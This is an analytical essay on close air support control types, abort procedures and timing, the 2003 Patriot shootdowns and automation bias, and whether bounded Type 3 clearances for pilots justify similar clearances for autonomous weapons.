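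The Joint Chiefs of Staff are right not to give the types a fixed ranking, but the 2014 warning does not mean that the types are interchangeable. If everything else is equal, Type 2 has an advantage over Type 3 for any mistake that the controller can notice between attacks. In practice other things are rarely equal, because Type 2's extra calls take up the controller's attention and may keep a company under fire for longer.

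The type of control does not determine accuracy either. A satellite-guided bomb sent to the same coordinates should land in the same place under Type 2 and Type 3, even if the coordinates are wrong.

The type also does not show how much human judgment goes into a strike. In a Type 2 attack on coordinates through cloud, the controller may be relying on a drone's video, and the crew cannot see the target. In a Type 3 attack on a column in clear weather, the staff has approved the targeting data, the controller has live information about the column, and a pilot must find and look at each vehicle before bombing it. More people examine the target in the Type 3 attack, even though the controller decides less often.

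The crew has a role in every type of control. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the exchange between controller and crew as a "two-way dialogue", in which the crew should give the commander all the information needed for the decision. They hold the ground commander responsible for the result, provided the crew has passed on everything relevant and has the correct target. A pilot who sees children near a vehicle and says nothing, for example, has not met that condition.

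Under Type 3, pilots take over the decisions that the controller gives up. An autonomous weapon would have no pilot to do this, so the three types are not steps from human control towards autonomy.

### Brady's convoy

Brady's criticism of current practice centres on the link between control and the risk of friendly fire. He begins with an attack based on a real one in Operation Inherent Resolve, the US-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. An aircrew has found a convoy, and a controller tells the crew that the attack will be Type 2, with single satellite-guided bombs 30 seconds apart and clearance given on the final run. The nearest friendly troops are 40 kilometres away. In strikes like this, Brady writes, the controlling staff may be hundreds of kilometres from the target and talking by satellite radio.

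The friendly troops were 40 kilometres from the convoy, so they would have had to travel at 240 kilometres an hour to reach it within a ten-minute Type 3 window. Even with an hour-long window, they would have had to travel straight towards it at 40 kilometres an hour. The risk of friendly fire was therefore practically nil, which made this an obvious case for Type 3 under the 2003 test.

Brady blames this partly on the fire support coordination line, which commanders draw on the map ahead of their troops. The line is meant to show how much coordination an attack needs, but he argues that people treat everything on the near side of it as close air support. The US Army often drew the line more than 100 kilometres ahead of its troops during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in recent exercises it has been 30 to 40 kilometres ahead. Crews can find and attack targets on their own initiative beyond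 the line, but on the near side they must wait for approval, even where no friendly soldier is within reach of a bomb.

Habit matters too. In Brady's decade of practice, preplanned missions were rare. Even when planners had settled a strike in detail, controllers and crews felt they had to read and confirm the 9-line over the radio, although nothing had changed.

He objects that this wastes what aircrew can do. Artillery crews usually fire at a location that somebody else has given them, whereas pilots can often find a target and aim at it themselves. Against an equally capable enemy, he expects the side that decides faster to have the advantage, and a crew that waits for approval of every target decides slowly. He also finds Type 3 as now practised too passive, because a commander approves several strikes only after somebody has nominated a target. He describes Type 3 as several strikes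 on the same target, but the 2014 definition also allows several targets.

Brady would keep close control near the troops and loosen it farther out. Commanders could draw an additional line, as the US Marine Corps does, beyond which the risk to friendly forces is low enough for interdiction procedures. They could also issue 9-lines in advance with Type 3 control, or set engagement areas with specific restrictions. If a target appeared outside those areas, or the situation on the ground changed, the controller would go back to clearing individual attacks.

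He calls such strikes "increasingly common" but offers only one example and his own experience, with no count. He is also an A-10 pilot arguing that aircrew should have more freedom, although his point about distance does not depend on who makes it.

Brady himself accepts the first premise of the case for tighter control, that a strike in a land commander's area can affect later operations. It can destroy a bridge the troops will need, or harm civilians whose area they will have to cross. He therefore wants the land commander to approve strikes there and make sure their effects help the wider operation.

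Distance from friendly troops does not make civilians safer. It may put them in more danger, because 40 kilometres from the nearest friendly soldier there may be nobody on the ground who can look at the convoy. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of US-inflicted civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and a crew can misidentify a vehicle at any distance from its own side. Commanders in the campaign against Islamic State may have kept Type 2 for this reason, although Brady's account does not mention it.

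These reasons justify careful approval of the target more clearly than they justify a separate clearance for every bomb. A distant headquarters may have intelligence about the convoy or know of a refugee route nearby, and it can use that knowledge before the first release. Clearing each later bomb separately helps only if the controller can learn something new between bombs. With bombs 30 seconds apart, the controller has little time to notice a civilian car, decide what to do and speak.

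Live video makes the separate clearances more useful, even when it comes from the attacking aircraft's own camera, because a second person can notice something different in the same pictures. Before the Uruzgan attack in 2010, the analysts who reported children had to rely on others to pass on the warning. A controller who is watching the video and can refuse the next bomb would be better placed to act than those analysts were.

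Brady's proposals fit best where the enemy is a column of tanks on open ground and the staff knows that civilians have left. They fit much less well against fighters who travel in ordinary cars and lorries, as Islamic State's often did. There, a commander who gave crews the freedom Brady wants would still have to decide who checks each vehicle for civilians, and the distance to the nearest friendly troops would not help with that decision.

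## Aborting an attack, and how much time there is to do it

The controller of Brady's convoy strike could abort it at any point, as in all three types of control, but only as fast as somebody could notice a problem and warn the crew.

### The abort call

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the controller to abort an attack if the aircraft is not lined up on the correct target, if friendly troops appear to be in danger, or if the aircrew's safety requires it.

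An enemy on the same frequency could stop an attack with a false abort call, so the flight and the controller can agree on a code. At check-in the flight leader reads out a group of letters chosen for that flight alone. The controller looks up the group in an authentication document, finds the one-letter reply and writes it down without transmitting it. In the manual's example, the flight Spike 41 gives "Bravo Romeo Tango" and the reply is D, so the controller stops the attack by saying "abort Delta" three times. An enemy who overheard the check-in would still not know the reply. Without a code, the controller says "abort" three times.

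Once a crew has called "in", everyone else should stay off the radio until the controller has answered, except that anyone who thinks an abort is necessary should call one. A rifleman who sees a friendly patrol walking towards the target probably won't know the abort code, and the crew must then judge whether the voice is genuine. Obeying a false abort usually wastes one pass, while ignoring a real one may get people killed, so a sensible crew would break off and ask.

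### What the controller has to notice

Throughout an attack, the controller must track the aircraft, the friendly troops and the area around the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also advise estimating how long the run will take and updating the estimate from the crew's calls. A jet flying at 200 metres per second covers the eight nautical miles from Maple to the wood in about 74 seconds. Its bomb takes 17 seconds to fall, so an abort must reach the crew within about 57 seconds of the "IP inbound" call.

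Each reason for aborting depends on different information. To stop an aircraft flying toward the wrong place, the controller must see it or know its heading, which is one reason the Joint Chiefs give for trying to see the aircraft even in Types 2 and 3. To protect a patrol, the controller needs the patrol's current position, which may come only over the company's own radio. Nobody will notice civilians driving into the area unless someone has a live view of it.

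The first bomb can block that view. Smoke and dust may hide the target for several minutes, according to the Joint Chiefs. In a Type 2 attack, the controller can wait for the smoke to clear before saying "cleared hot" again. In a Type 3 attack, the jets may make another pass immediately. The controller can still call an abort on the grounds that the road is no longer visible, but must choose to do so, perhaps while the commander is asking for more bombs.

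### What silence means

In Types 1 and 2, a crew that hears nothing from the controller, for example because the radio has failed, may not release weapons. In Type 3, a crew that hears nothing may continue its attacks once it has called "commencing engagement".

| What happens | Types 1 and 2, before "cleared hot" | Type 3, after "commencing engagement" |
|---|---|---|
| The radio fails | No release | Attacks continue within the limits |
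| The controller is wounded or distracted | No release | Attacks continue within the limits |
| The controller sees danger and the radio works | The controller withholds clearance or aborts | The controller must abort |
| The controller has the wrong target in mind | Release on the wrong target | Repeated releases on the wrong target |

Calling off an attack whenever the radio is silent can also get people killed, because a company under fire may need the bomb. If the radio fails one time in 20, the pilot misses the clearance for one in 20 Type 2 attacks, which then don't happen, and misses one in 20 abort calls under Type 3, so those attacks go ahead. Which failure is worse depends on how often an abort is needed and what happens without it.

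The types differ partly in how long a pilot who hears nothing further may release a weapon. In Type 2, that period lasts only the few seconds between "cleared hot" and the bomb leaving the aircraft, whereas a Type 3 window can last ten minutes. With a window that long, a fixed end is valuable because it stops the attacks without anyone having to notice a problem or get through on the radio.

### After the weapon has left the aircraft

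In 2014 the Joint Chiefs of Staff added guidance on post-launch abort, in which the crew steers a weapon already in flight away from its target. They describe the ability of guided weapons to do this as "very limited". Weapons in close air support typically fly for less than 30 seconds, and the crew has to act early in the flight to move the impact point a useful distance.

Few weapons are suitable for a post-launch abort. The Joint Chiefs list the Hellfire, a laser-guided missile, as suitable, but advise against attempting a post-launch abort with the Paveway II or the GBU-54, two kinds of laser-guided bomb. Any crew that would be unable to carry out a post-launch abort must tell the supported commander through the controller.

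The commander has to approve the plan before the attack, including the abort point, which is where the weapon will be sent if the attack is aborted. The abort point must meet requirements the commander sets, and so must the ground between it and the target, presumably because a weapon that has not finished turning will land somewhere in between. The controller gives the crew the abort point as a restriction, either as a location or as a direction and distance from the target, along with the circumstances in which to use it. The crew reads this back. The controller must then say "post launch abort approved as briefed", because knowing the abort point does not give the crew permission to use it.

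A crew may not divert a missile in flight without express approval, a rule the Joint Chiefs sum up as "silence is not consent". The rule holds even if the crew sees a child run towards the target after launch. This is hard to accept, but the crew may not know who is at the new impact point. The Joint Chiefs warn that moving the impact point can greatly increase the risk to civilians and friendly troops, and they urge particular caution in towns.

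They call the procedure a last resort for rare cases. It slows the attack, is difficult to carry out and adds risks. They also say that nobody should present it to decision makers as a workable way to reduce collateral damage. A commander who accepted a doubtful strike because the missile could be diverted would be relying on the part of the plan most likely to fail.

### A timeline

The Joint Chiefs of Staff give no reaction times, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose a helicopter fires a Hellfire at a vehicle on the road near the wood, and the missile flies for 25 seconds. A civilian car then turns onto the road. The controller takes three seconds to notice it and decide (n), and three more to speak (s). The crew takes two seconds to react (r), and the missile needs seven to steer clear (m).

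An ordinary abort works only if the car appears at least n + s + r = 8 seconds before launch. With a flight time F of 25 seconds, the target is beyond saving for the last

n + s + r + F = 33 seconds

before impact. An approved post-launch abort replaces F with m and shortens this to 15 seconds.

| Car appears | Crew has reacted by | Ordinary abort only | Post-launch abort approved |
|---|---|---|---|
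| 10 seconds before launch | 2 seconds before launch | No launch | No launch |
| 5 seconds before launch | 3 seconds after launch | Missile hits the target | Missile steers clear by 10 seconds |
| 5 seconds after launch | 13 seconds after launch | Missile hits the target | Missile steers clear by 20 seconds |
| 12 seconds after launch | 20 seconds after launch | Missile hits the target | Too late by 2 seconds |

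The attack can no longer be aborted from ten seconds after launch, which leaves 15 seconds before impact. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 200 metres in that time. Without a post-launch abort, the last chance to abort would come 33 seconds before impact, and the car would travel about 460 metres.

Being able to abort after launch gains F − m seconds, here 18, so it helps least when the weapon is fired at close range. The Cobras at the airfield began 3,200 metres from their targets. A missile averaging 300 metres per second would cover that in about 11 seconds, so the gain would be only about four seconds.

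Some of the assumptions are generous. Three seconds for noticing is enough only if the controller is watching the road. A controller who looks at it once every 20 seconds, between talking to the company commander and the artillery, would take ten seconds longer on average. The Joint Chiefs also describe the communications delay of unmanned aircraft as significant. If the video and the order each arrive two seconds late, the 33 seconds become 37.

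The rate of attack also matters. The attacks on the column come every 75 seconds on average. If each bomb is beyond recall for 33 seconds, a car that arrives at a random moment has a 44 per cent chance (33 divided by 75) of arriving when it is too late to stop the next bomb. An abort prevents the remaining attacks. With bombs 30 seconds apart, as in Brady's convoy strike, at least one is always beyond recall, so even with a separate clearance for each bomb, the controller could only have limited how many more fell after the first warning.

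### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US crews supervising the Patriot, a largely automated system of radar and interceptor missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, their task was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

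*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how crews share the work with the machine. Two operators sit in the command module. The software classifies radar detections, for example as aircraft or missiles, using features such as flight path, and shows the results as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the operators make all the critical firing decisions. In automatic mode, once an operator has set the system to "ready", it can fire without further human action, and the operators have a few seconds to veto it.

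The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* puts the loss at 02:48 local time on 23 March. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. The crew sent a signal asking it to identify itself as friendly, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

The operators had about a minute to decide. Bode and Watts quote the ministry's finding that Patriot training taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They also report that a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision. The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

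The crew launched the missile itself on the software's advice, so it did more than fail to use a veto. FlightGlobal (2004) says the battery was in "autonomous mode" but connects this with its communications equipment, so the phrase probably means that the battery was working without its headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

The US and British findings differ in emphasis. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command blamed a failure in the Tornado's identification equipment and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within its rules. Central Command found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline. In Britain, the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the jet, and listed the failure of the jet's identification equipment among several contributory factors.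 The British inquiry also criticised the Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine and training. The British account is more convincing because a silent transponder explains why the crew got no answer, but not why the software classified the jet as a missile.

On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The software had apparently classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not describe the crew's decisions, so this case is weaker evidence about human supervision than the Tornado case.

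### Why the operators did not stop it

The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties during the 30 days of the campaign and only nine engagements of ballistic missiles. With so few missiles among so many friendly flights, even a low error rate would make a large share of the software's alarms false. Suppose it recognised all nine missiles and wrongly flagged one friendly sortie in 10,000. It would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. An operator who knew only that the software was right about 99.99 per cent of friendly flights would trust its alarms too much.

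Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The US Army called this rate unacceptable, though 11 engagements are too few to estimate it precisely (the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2 to 52 per cent).

The operators also had little to check the screen against. The identification system had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links between air defence units were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone". A crew with a minute to spare but no second source of information could do little but wait to see if the symbol changed. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the symbol had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed the battery's crew.

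Bode and Watts call the operators' readiness to accept the software's classification automation bias, meaning too much confidence in automated systems. That fairly describes how the Army trained them, but an accident inquiry cannot measure how much the bias mattered, because nobody can rerun that minute without a classification on the screen. The crew might have fired anyway at a fast object that was approaching it and did not answer.

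Operators can also trust a system too little. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard. Its captain decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. Bode and Watts report that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the captain's crew told him it was descending. Nobody senior checked the display. The captain of another American ship, the Sides, had the same radar data and held his fire because the aircraft did not behave like an attacker.

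In January 2020 an Iranian crew had about ten seconds to interpret its radar before it shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. By Iran's account, the operator asked his superiors for permission, but jamming or heavy traffic blocked the request and he fired anyway. The rule for Types 1 and 2 would have required him to hold fire when he got no answer.

Bode and Watts chose these cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show how often supervisors stop a wrong attack. The decision by the crew of the Sides to hold fire is known mainly because the Vincennes fired. The cases do show that extra time is not enough to prevent a wrong attack, since the crew with four minutes made as serious a mistake as the crew with ten seconds.

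Giving people more control can also make a defence too slow. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, but it also judged the Patriots' missile defence a substantial success. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. After the shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from an Air Force authority before firing. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for many years, wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for such a request.

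A controller in close air support usually has an easier choice than a Patriot crew. The controller's own life rarely depends on the attack going ahead, except when the enemy is about to overrun the position. Aborting a bomb run normally means losing one attack, and the jets can come round again.

### When the power to abort is real

The power to abort an attack gives real control over a particular danger if someone will learn of the danger in time for a call to take effect, and from a source that does not simply repeat the weapon's own mistake. The call must also reach the aircraft, and the person making it must know when an abort is justified and be willing to call it. If any of these conditions is missing, the power is only formal. The controller at Nasiriyah had a quarter of an hour to stop the A-10s, but he could not see the vehicles and believed they were Iraqi, so in practice he had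 no control over the danger to Charlie Company.

A controller's power to abort may be useful early in an attack but only formal later. In the half-hour attack on the tree line, a controller with a drone overhead could stop the B-52 between bombs. If the drone leaves after ten minutes, the controller still has the authority to abort, but is unlikely to learn of anything in the remaining 20 minutes that would justify using it. A controller who took the power seriously would abort when the drone left, or make its presence a condition of the clearance.

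Agreeing beforehand on what should stop an attack, as the rules for post-launch abort require, makes the power to abort more useful. If the crew knows that any civilian car on the road ends the attack, it can act on what its own sensor shows. This removes the three seconds of speech from the timeline, and it also works when the radio doesn't.

Some dangers arise too quickly for even a post-launch abort. A car approaching the column at 50 kilometres an hour from a village one kilometre away takes 72 seconds to arrive, which gives an attentive controller time to stop any bomb that could hit it. A driver who climbs down from a lorry parked ten metres from the target and walks towards it arrives in about seven seconds, so the controller would have to deal with the lorry before giving clearance.

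## Whether a clearance given to a pilot is a precedent for one given to a machine

A pilot might see the driver climb down from the lorry and withhold the bomb without being told to. An aircraft with no crew would withhold it only if its designers had foreseen the situation and its sensors could distinguish a man from a fence post. Whether a controller could reasonably give such an aircraft a Type 3 clearance depends on how much of Type 3's safety comes from the limits the controller sets and how much comes from the crew.

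### What counts as an autonomous weapon

US policy rests on *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a directive that the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) issued in 2012. Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the January 2023 revision was its first major update.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without an operator. A human-supervised autonomous weapon can too, but its operators can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

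The wording of a clearance can decide whether a missile counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous, even though it might hit the same vehicle in either case. Suppose a jet fires a missile that homes on vehicles by itself. If the pilot has picked out five particular vehicles and the missile attacks whichever its seeker finds first, a person has selected the group, and the missile is semi-autonomous. If the clearance covers any armoured vehicle between the bridge and the farm, the missile's software has to identify which objects on that road are armoured vehicles, and the missile is autonomous.

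The 2023 wording may not last. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an April revision of US targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present a human initiates them, so the change resembles a move from Type 2 to Type 3. A Spanish version of the story, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials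 were working to near-term deadlines by December.

### Loops and levels

Public debate mostly uses simpler terms. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon uses force only on a human command, "on the loop" if the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can override it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon acts without any human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) takes these definitions from the campaign group Human Rights Watch. The philosopher Wood (2026) prefers "off the loop", meaning that a person has decided to deploy the weapon but nobody can guide or override it afterward.

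Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, divided human control into five levels. The table lists them, as slightly modified in Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, beside the nearest practice in close air support.

| Level | Loop term | US definition | Nearest practice in close air support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A human selects the target and starts the attack | In | Semi-autonomous | Type 1 or 2, when the controller picks the target |
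| 2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses | In | Semi-autonomous | Type 2, when the crew offers several targets |
| 3. A program selects a target and a human must approve | In | Semi-autonomous | Type 2, when the crew finds the target, as with Brady's convoy |
| 4. A program selects and engages, and a human can abort | On | Human-supervised autonomous | Type 3 while the controller follows the attacks |
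| 5. A program selects and engages on goals set beforehand | Out | Autonomous | Type 3 after the radio has failed |

The last column fits only if the crew is treated as the program, and the match fails there because the loop terms describe a weapon, while the types of control describe how a controller deals with a crew. An F-16 that bombs the vehicle column with GPS-guided bombs under Type 3 carries only semi-autonomous weapons, because the pilot selects each vehicle. The controller is on the loop and the pilot is in it. If the controller then aborts and briefs a Type 2 attack, the controller moves into the loop, although the aircraft and its bombs are the same.

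A Type 2 clearance can also give less control than its label suggests. A controller could say "cleared hot" for the launch of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to crash into. This would meet the Type 2 requirement to clear each release separately, but ten minutes later the munition might pick a different vehicle from the one the controller intended. Clearing each release gives control over the choice of target only because ordinary bombs go where the crew sends them.

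Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer who was his department's first chief responsible AI ethics officer, makes a related complaint in the magazine Providence about the idea of a human "in the loop". His example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot identifies a radar contact as hostile and fires. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of airspace, turns on its own radar, picks up the contact and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop only if the loop includes the decision to fire as well as the interception. Chapa also objects to defining a person's job by its place in a machine's process. He would define the human task first and then ask where a machine can help.

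He adds that the Pentagon has never had a general policy of keeping a human in the loop, though officials often tell audiences that it has. It has made that commitment only for nuclear weapons. For other weapons, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The loop terms don't describe the quality of the human's involvement either. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) imagine a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a bulb lights up. That person is in the loop but doesn't know what the weapon is firing at.

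### The argument from precedent

Horowitz and Scharre come close to comparing close air support with autonomous weapons when they list ground controllers among the people who already control weapons, alongside pilots who fire at aircraft they cannot see and crews who supervise automatic missile defences. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College, proposes that commanders authorise autonomous weapons through training, release authority and restrictions, much as they authorise other munitions. No published work appears to compare Types 1 to 3 with autonomous weapons directly, so the argument below is a reconstruction, not any one author's position.

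1. Type 3 lets the shooter choose targets and timing without approval of each attack.
2. This is acceptable because a human sets limits, monitors the attacks and can abort them.
3. A machine can be held to the same limits, with the same monitoring and the same power to abort.
4. A bounded clearance for a machine is therefore acceptable human control.

The argument from Type 3 control to autonomous weapons works only if limits, monitoring and the power to abort are enough to make Type 3 acceptable. If they are only part of the reason, a machine could operate under all three and still lack whatever else makes Type 3 acceptable.

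### What a pilot chooses under Type 3

The clearance determines whether the shooter chooses the targets. In the 2014 version of Razor 11, the crews attacking the five vehicles choose the order, timing and number of passes, but not what counts as a target. In the terms of the US directive, a human has selected a specific group. Software that did only what those crews did could be semi-autonomous, and few people would need a precedent to accept it.

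The kill boxes of 2003 gave crews a wider choice of targets. A pilot with permission to attack Iraqi forces in a block of ground had to find vehicles and decide which were Iraqi and worth attacking. That task is much closer to what an autonomous weapon does, so it is the stronger precedent. It also relied far more on the judgment of the pilots, who were often far from friendly troops.

Someone could easily cite the tight control of the five vehicles as proof that Type 3 is safe, then use it to justify a different kind of clearance, one more like a kill box.

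### The second judge

Type 3 control is acceptable partly because of the crew, and not only because of limits, monitoring and the power to abort. Pilots look at the target, may notice civilians the controller cannot see, can refuse to release a weapon, and are legally accountable for what they do. At Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes, though nobody had told them to.

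Every combination of type and method requires a human to identify the target before the controller gives clearance. A sensor can meet this requirement only if somebody is watching its picture. The combinations differ in who looks at the target again before each release.

| Combination | Who looks at the target again before each release | What goes if the aircraft has no crew |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, either method | The controller | A second look in bomb on target; the crew's check of the coordinates in bomb on coordinate |
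| Type 2, bomb on target | The crew, and the controller or an observer | A second look |
| Type 2, bomb on coordinate | The controller or an observer | The crew's check of the coordinates |
| Type 3, bomb on target | The crew | The only person certain to look at each target |
| Type 3, bomb on coordinate | Nobody has to | The crew's judgment of timing and number of bombs |

The precedent is strongest where the crew sees least of its targets. An uncrewed aircraft could bomb the tree line at fixed coordinates for half an hour with little loss of human judgment, since the B-52's crew was not examining individual soldiers. But that task hardly needs a weapon that selects targets. The precedent is weakest for bomb on target under Type 3, where the crew does the job an autonomous weapon would take over, picking out each vehicle.

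Software could also replace the human who first identifies the target. If software flags the vehicles in a drone's video and a busy staff officer accepts the flags, the first identification is partly made by a machine. If the weapon uses similar software, its agreement with that identification is much weaker evidence that the target is correct than a pilot's agreement would be.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to do three jobs. It should prevent breaches of the law of war when a machine goes wrong, keep somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Under Type 3 the controller and the crew share these jobs, and the crew makes the last decision before a bomb falls.

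Accountability would also be weaker. Under US doctrine, the ground commander's responsibility for the result depends partly on the crew having passed on everything relevant, and without a crew nobody can meet that condition. The commander would have to answer for the software's mistakes or plead that they were impossible to foresee. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect commanders to make that plea. They point out that the commander, the programmers and the manufacturer could each cite their limited part in the decision, and that criminal law requires proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness.

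Having human crews has not guaranteed accountability either, as the disputes over Zabul and the Tornado showed. But investigators could ask the people involved what they had seen and believed, and that is how they discovered the false belief about the strobes. An inquiry into a machine would depend on what its designers chose to record.

### Remotely crewed aircraft

A remotely crewed drone shows which of these losses come from taking people out of the aircraft and which come from taking them out of the decision. The crew sits in a ground station, perhaps on another continent, but follows the same procedures as a jet's crew and can refuse to release a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre describe drones of this kind as having a person in control of any weapons use at all times. A controller who gives a remote crew a Type 3 clearance therefore relies on much the same arrangement as with a jet.

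Unlike a pilot in the aircraft, a remote crew sees the ground through a narrow, delayed camera view and cannot look out of the cockpit to correct it. The Predator crew at Uruzgan watched the vehicles for hours and still misidentified them. But a drone can often stay over a target longer than a jet can, and its crew members have less reason to hurry because they are in no danger.

A jet crew that loses its radio under Type 3 control can still judge each attack. A remote crew that loses its link to the aircraft can't fire, whatever the controller has permitted. An autonomous aircraft that lost communications would keep attacking with nobody aboard to judge the attacks, unless it was programmed to stop. Type 3's rule that silence permits further attacks is tolerable partly because the pilot can still judge each one when the radio is silent.

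One person directing several aircraft is an intermediate case between a remote crew and no crew. DiNapoli discusses the US Air Force's planned uncrewed "wingmen", whose possible missions include attacks on ground targets. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, described the pilot of a crewed aircraft as "calling plays" for them. DiNapoli notes that people disagree about whether calling a play puts the pilot in, on or out of the loop.

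The pilot's time limits how many targets the pilot can check. If each check takes 20 seconds, a pilot who does nothing else can check 30 targets in ten minutes. Four wingmen making two attacks each would need only eight checks, which would leave the pilot time to fly their own aircraft. Sixteen wingmen making two attacks each would need 32, so some would have to attack without a check. As the formation grows, some attacks can therefore lose their second judge without anybody deciding to remove it.

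### Holding a machine to the same limits

A machine with a clock and a navigation system can easily enforce some of the limits in a Type 3 clearance, such as the time window, the area, the attack heading and the number of weapons, probably more reliably than a busy pilot can. The US directive requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. According to Deveraux, a US system that cannot do so must seek further guidance from an operator and, if it can't get any, return to base or destroy itself.

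Limits of this kind may be enough when everything inside them is a lawful target. Deveraux cites a 2018 US working paper that describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex and compares its use to artillery fire on an area. The tree line is a similar case.

"Armoured vehicles only" is a harder limit to apply, because somebody or something has to recognise an armoured vehicle. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes judging human control over a weapon by time, geography and discernment. Time and geography correspond to the time window and area of a Type 3 clearance. Discernment presumably covers what the pilot supplies, such as recognising the target.

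Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but may not be able to tell a tank from a bulldozer. If it attacked 95 per cent of the tanks it met and 20 per cent of the bulldozers, about 2 per cent of its attacks on a road with twelve tanks and one bulldozer would be on the bulldozer. Near a building site with two tanks and ten bulldozers, 51 per cent would be on bulldozers. The weapon and the instruction are the same in both places, so the controller's limit is only as good as the controller's knowledge of what else is there. If the controller forgot the building site, a pilot under Type 3 might make up for the mistake.

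Recognising people is harder still. Deveraux quotes the philosopher Leonard Kahn, who argues that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant, and Robert Sparrow, who points out that even a combatant may not be a legitimate target. A soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is protected. Sparrow concedes that in several kinds of warfare a machine could plausibly recognise surrender, and that in some roles the question seldom arises. Deveraux infers that policy could keep autonomous weapons away from soldiers on foot. That would rule out many close air support requests, since the enemy is often infantry.

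#### Mistakes that many machines share

Machines running the same software can all make the same mistake. Suppose each of 100 pilots meets a farm tractor and has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for an armoured vehicle and bombing it. If their errors are independent, they will bomb about one tractor on average, and almost never more than four. Now suppose 100 machines replace the pilots, their software fails on one model of tractor in a hundred, and all the farmers in the district drive the same model. There is a 99 per cent chance that no machine attacks a tractor and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. The average is the same, but in the bad case the controller has 100 wrong attacks to stop. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a failing autonomous weapon could engage a large number of wrong targets.

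Pilots' errors are not independent either, as the widespread false belief about strobes showed in Zabul. Engineers may be able to correct a fault in every machine at once, whereas an air force has to tell all its aircrew and rely on them to remember. But somebody has to find the fault first, and that may not happen until after an attack on the wrong people.

Amoroso and Tamburrini add that adversarial testing has shown deep-learning systems making strange mistakes that a person would easily detect. A controller can often guess what might confuse a pilot, such as two similar crossroads, and ask about it, but guessing what will confuse software is much harder.

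#### Correlation without conversation

The question about the short leg of the L-shaped building works because the crew has to answer from what it sees. A machine that reports "armoured vehicle, 94 per cent" is only repeating its classification with a confidence score, so if the classification is wrong, the report will be too.

The machine could instead send its picture to the controller, who could then count vehicles and look for the building. This would restore much of the correlation before the first attack, if the link works and the controller has time to look. For later attacks, somebody would have to look at each new picture, which would bring back the radio traffic that Type 3 was meant to save.

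Deveraux notes that the US directive calls for autonomous systems to be explainable to the relevant personnel, and he doubts that current machine learning can always be explained this way. He suggests that policy may have to rely more on auditing afterwards. Auditing may improve later attacks, but it can't replace correlation, which has to prevent a mistake in the current one.

### Weapons that already choose

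Defenders of the precedent can reply that soldiers have long used weapons that make part of the choice after launch. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, describes munitions that control some of their own behaviour after a person fires them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot systems and loitering munitions such as the Harpy, all of which can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a trigger pull for each shot. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with human-supervised defences of this kind.

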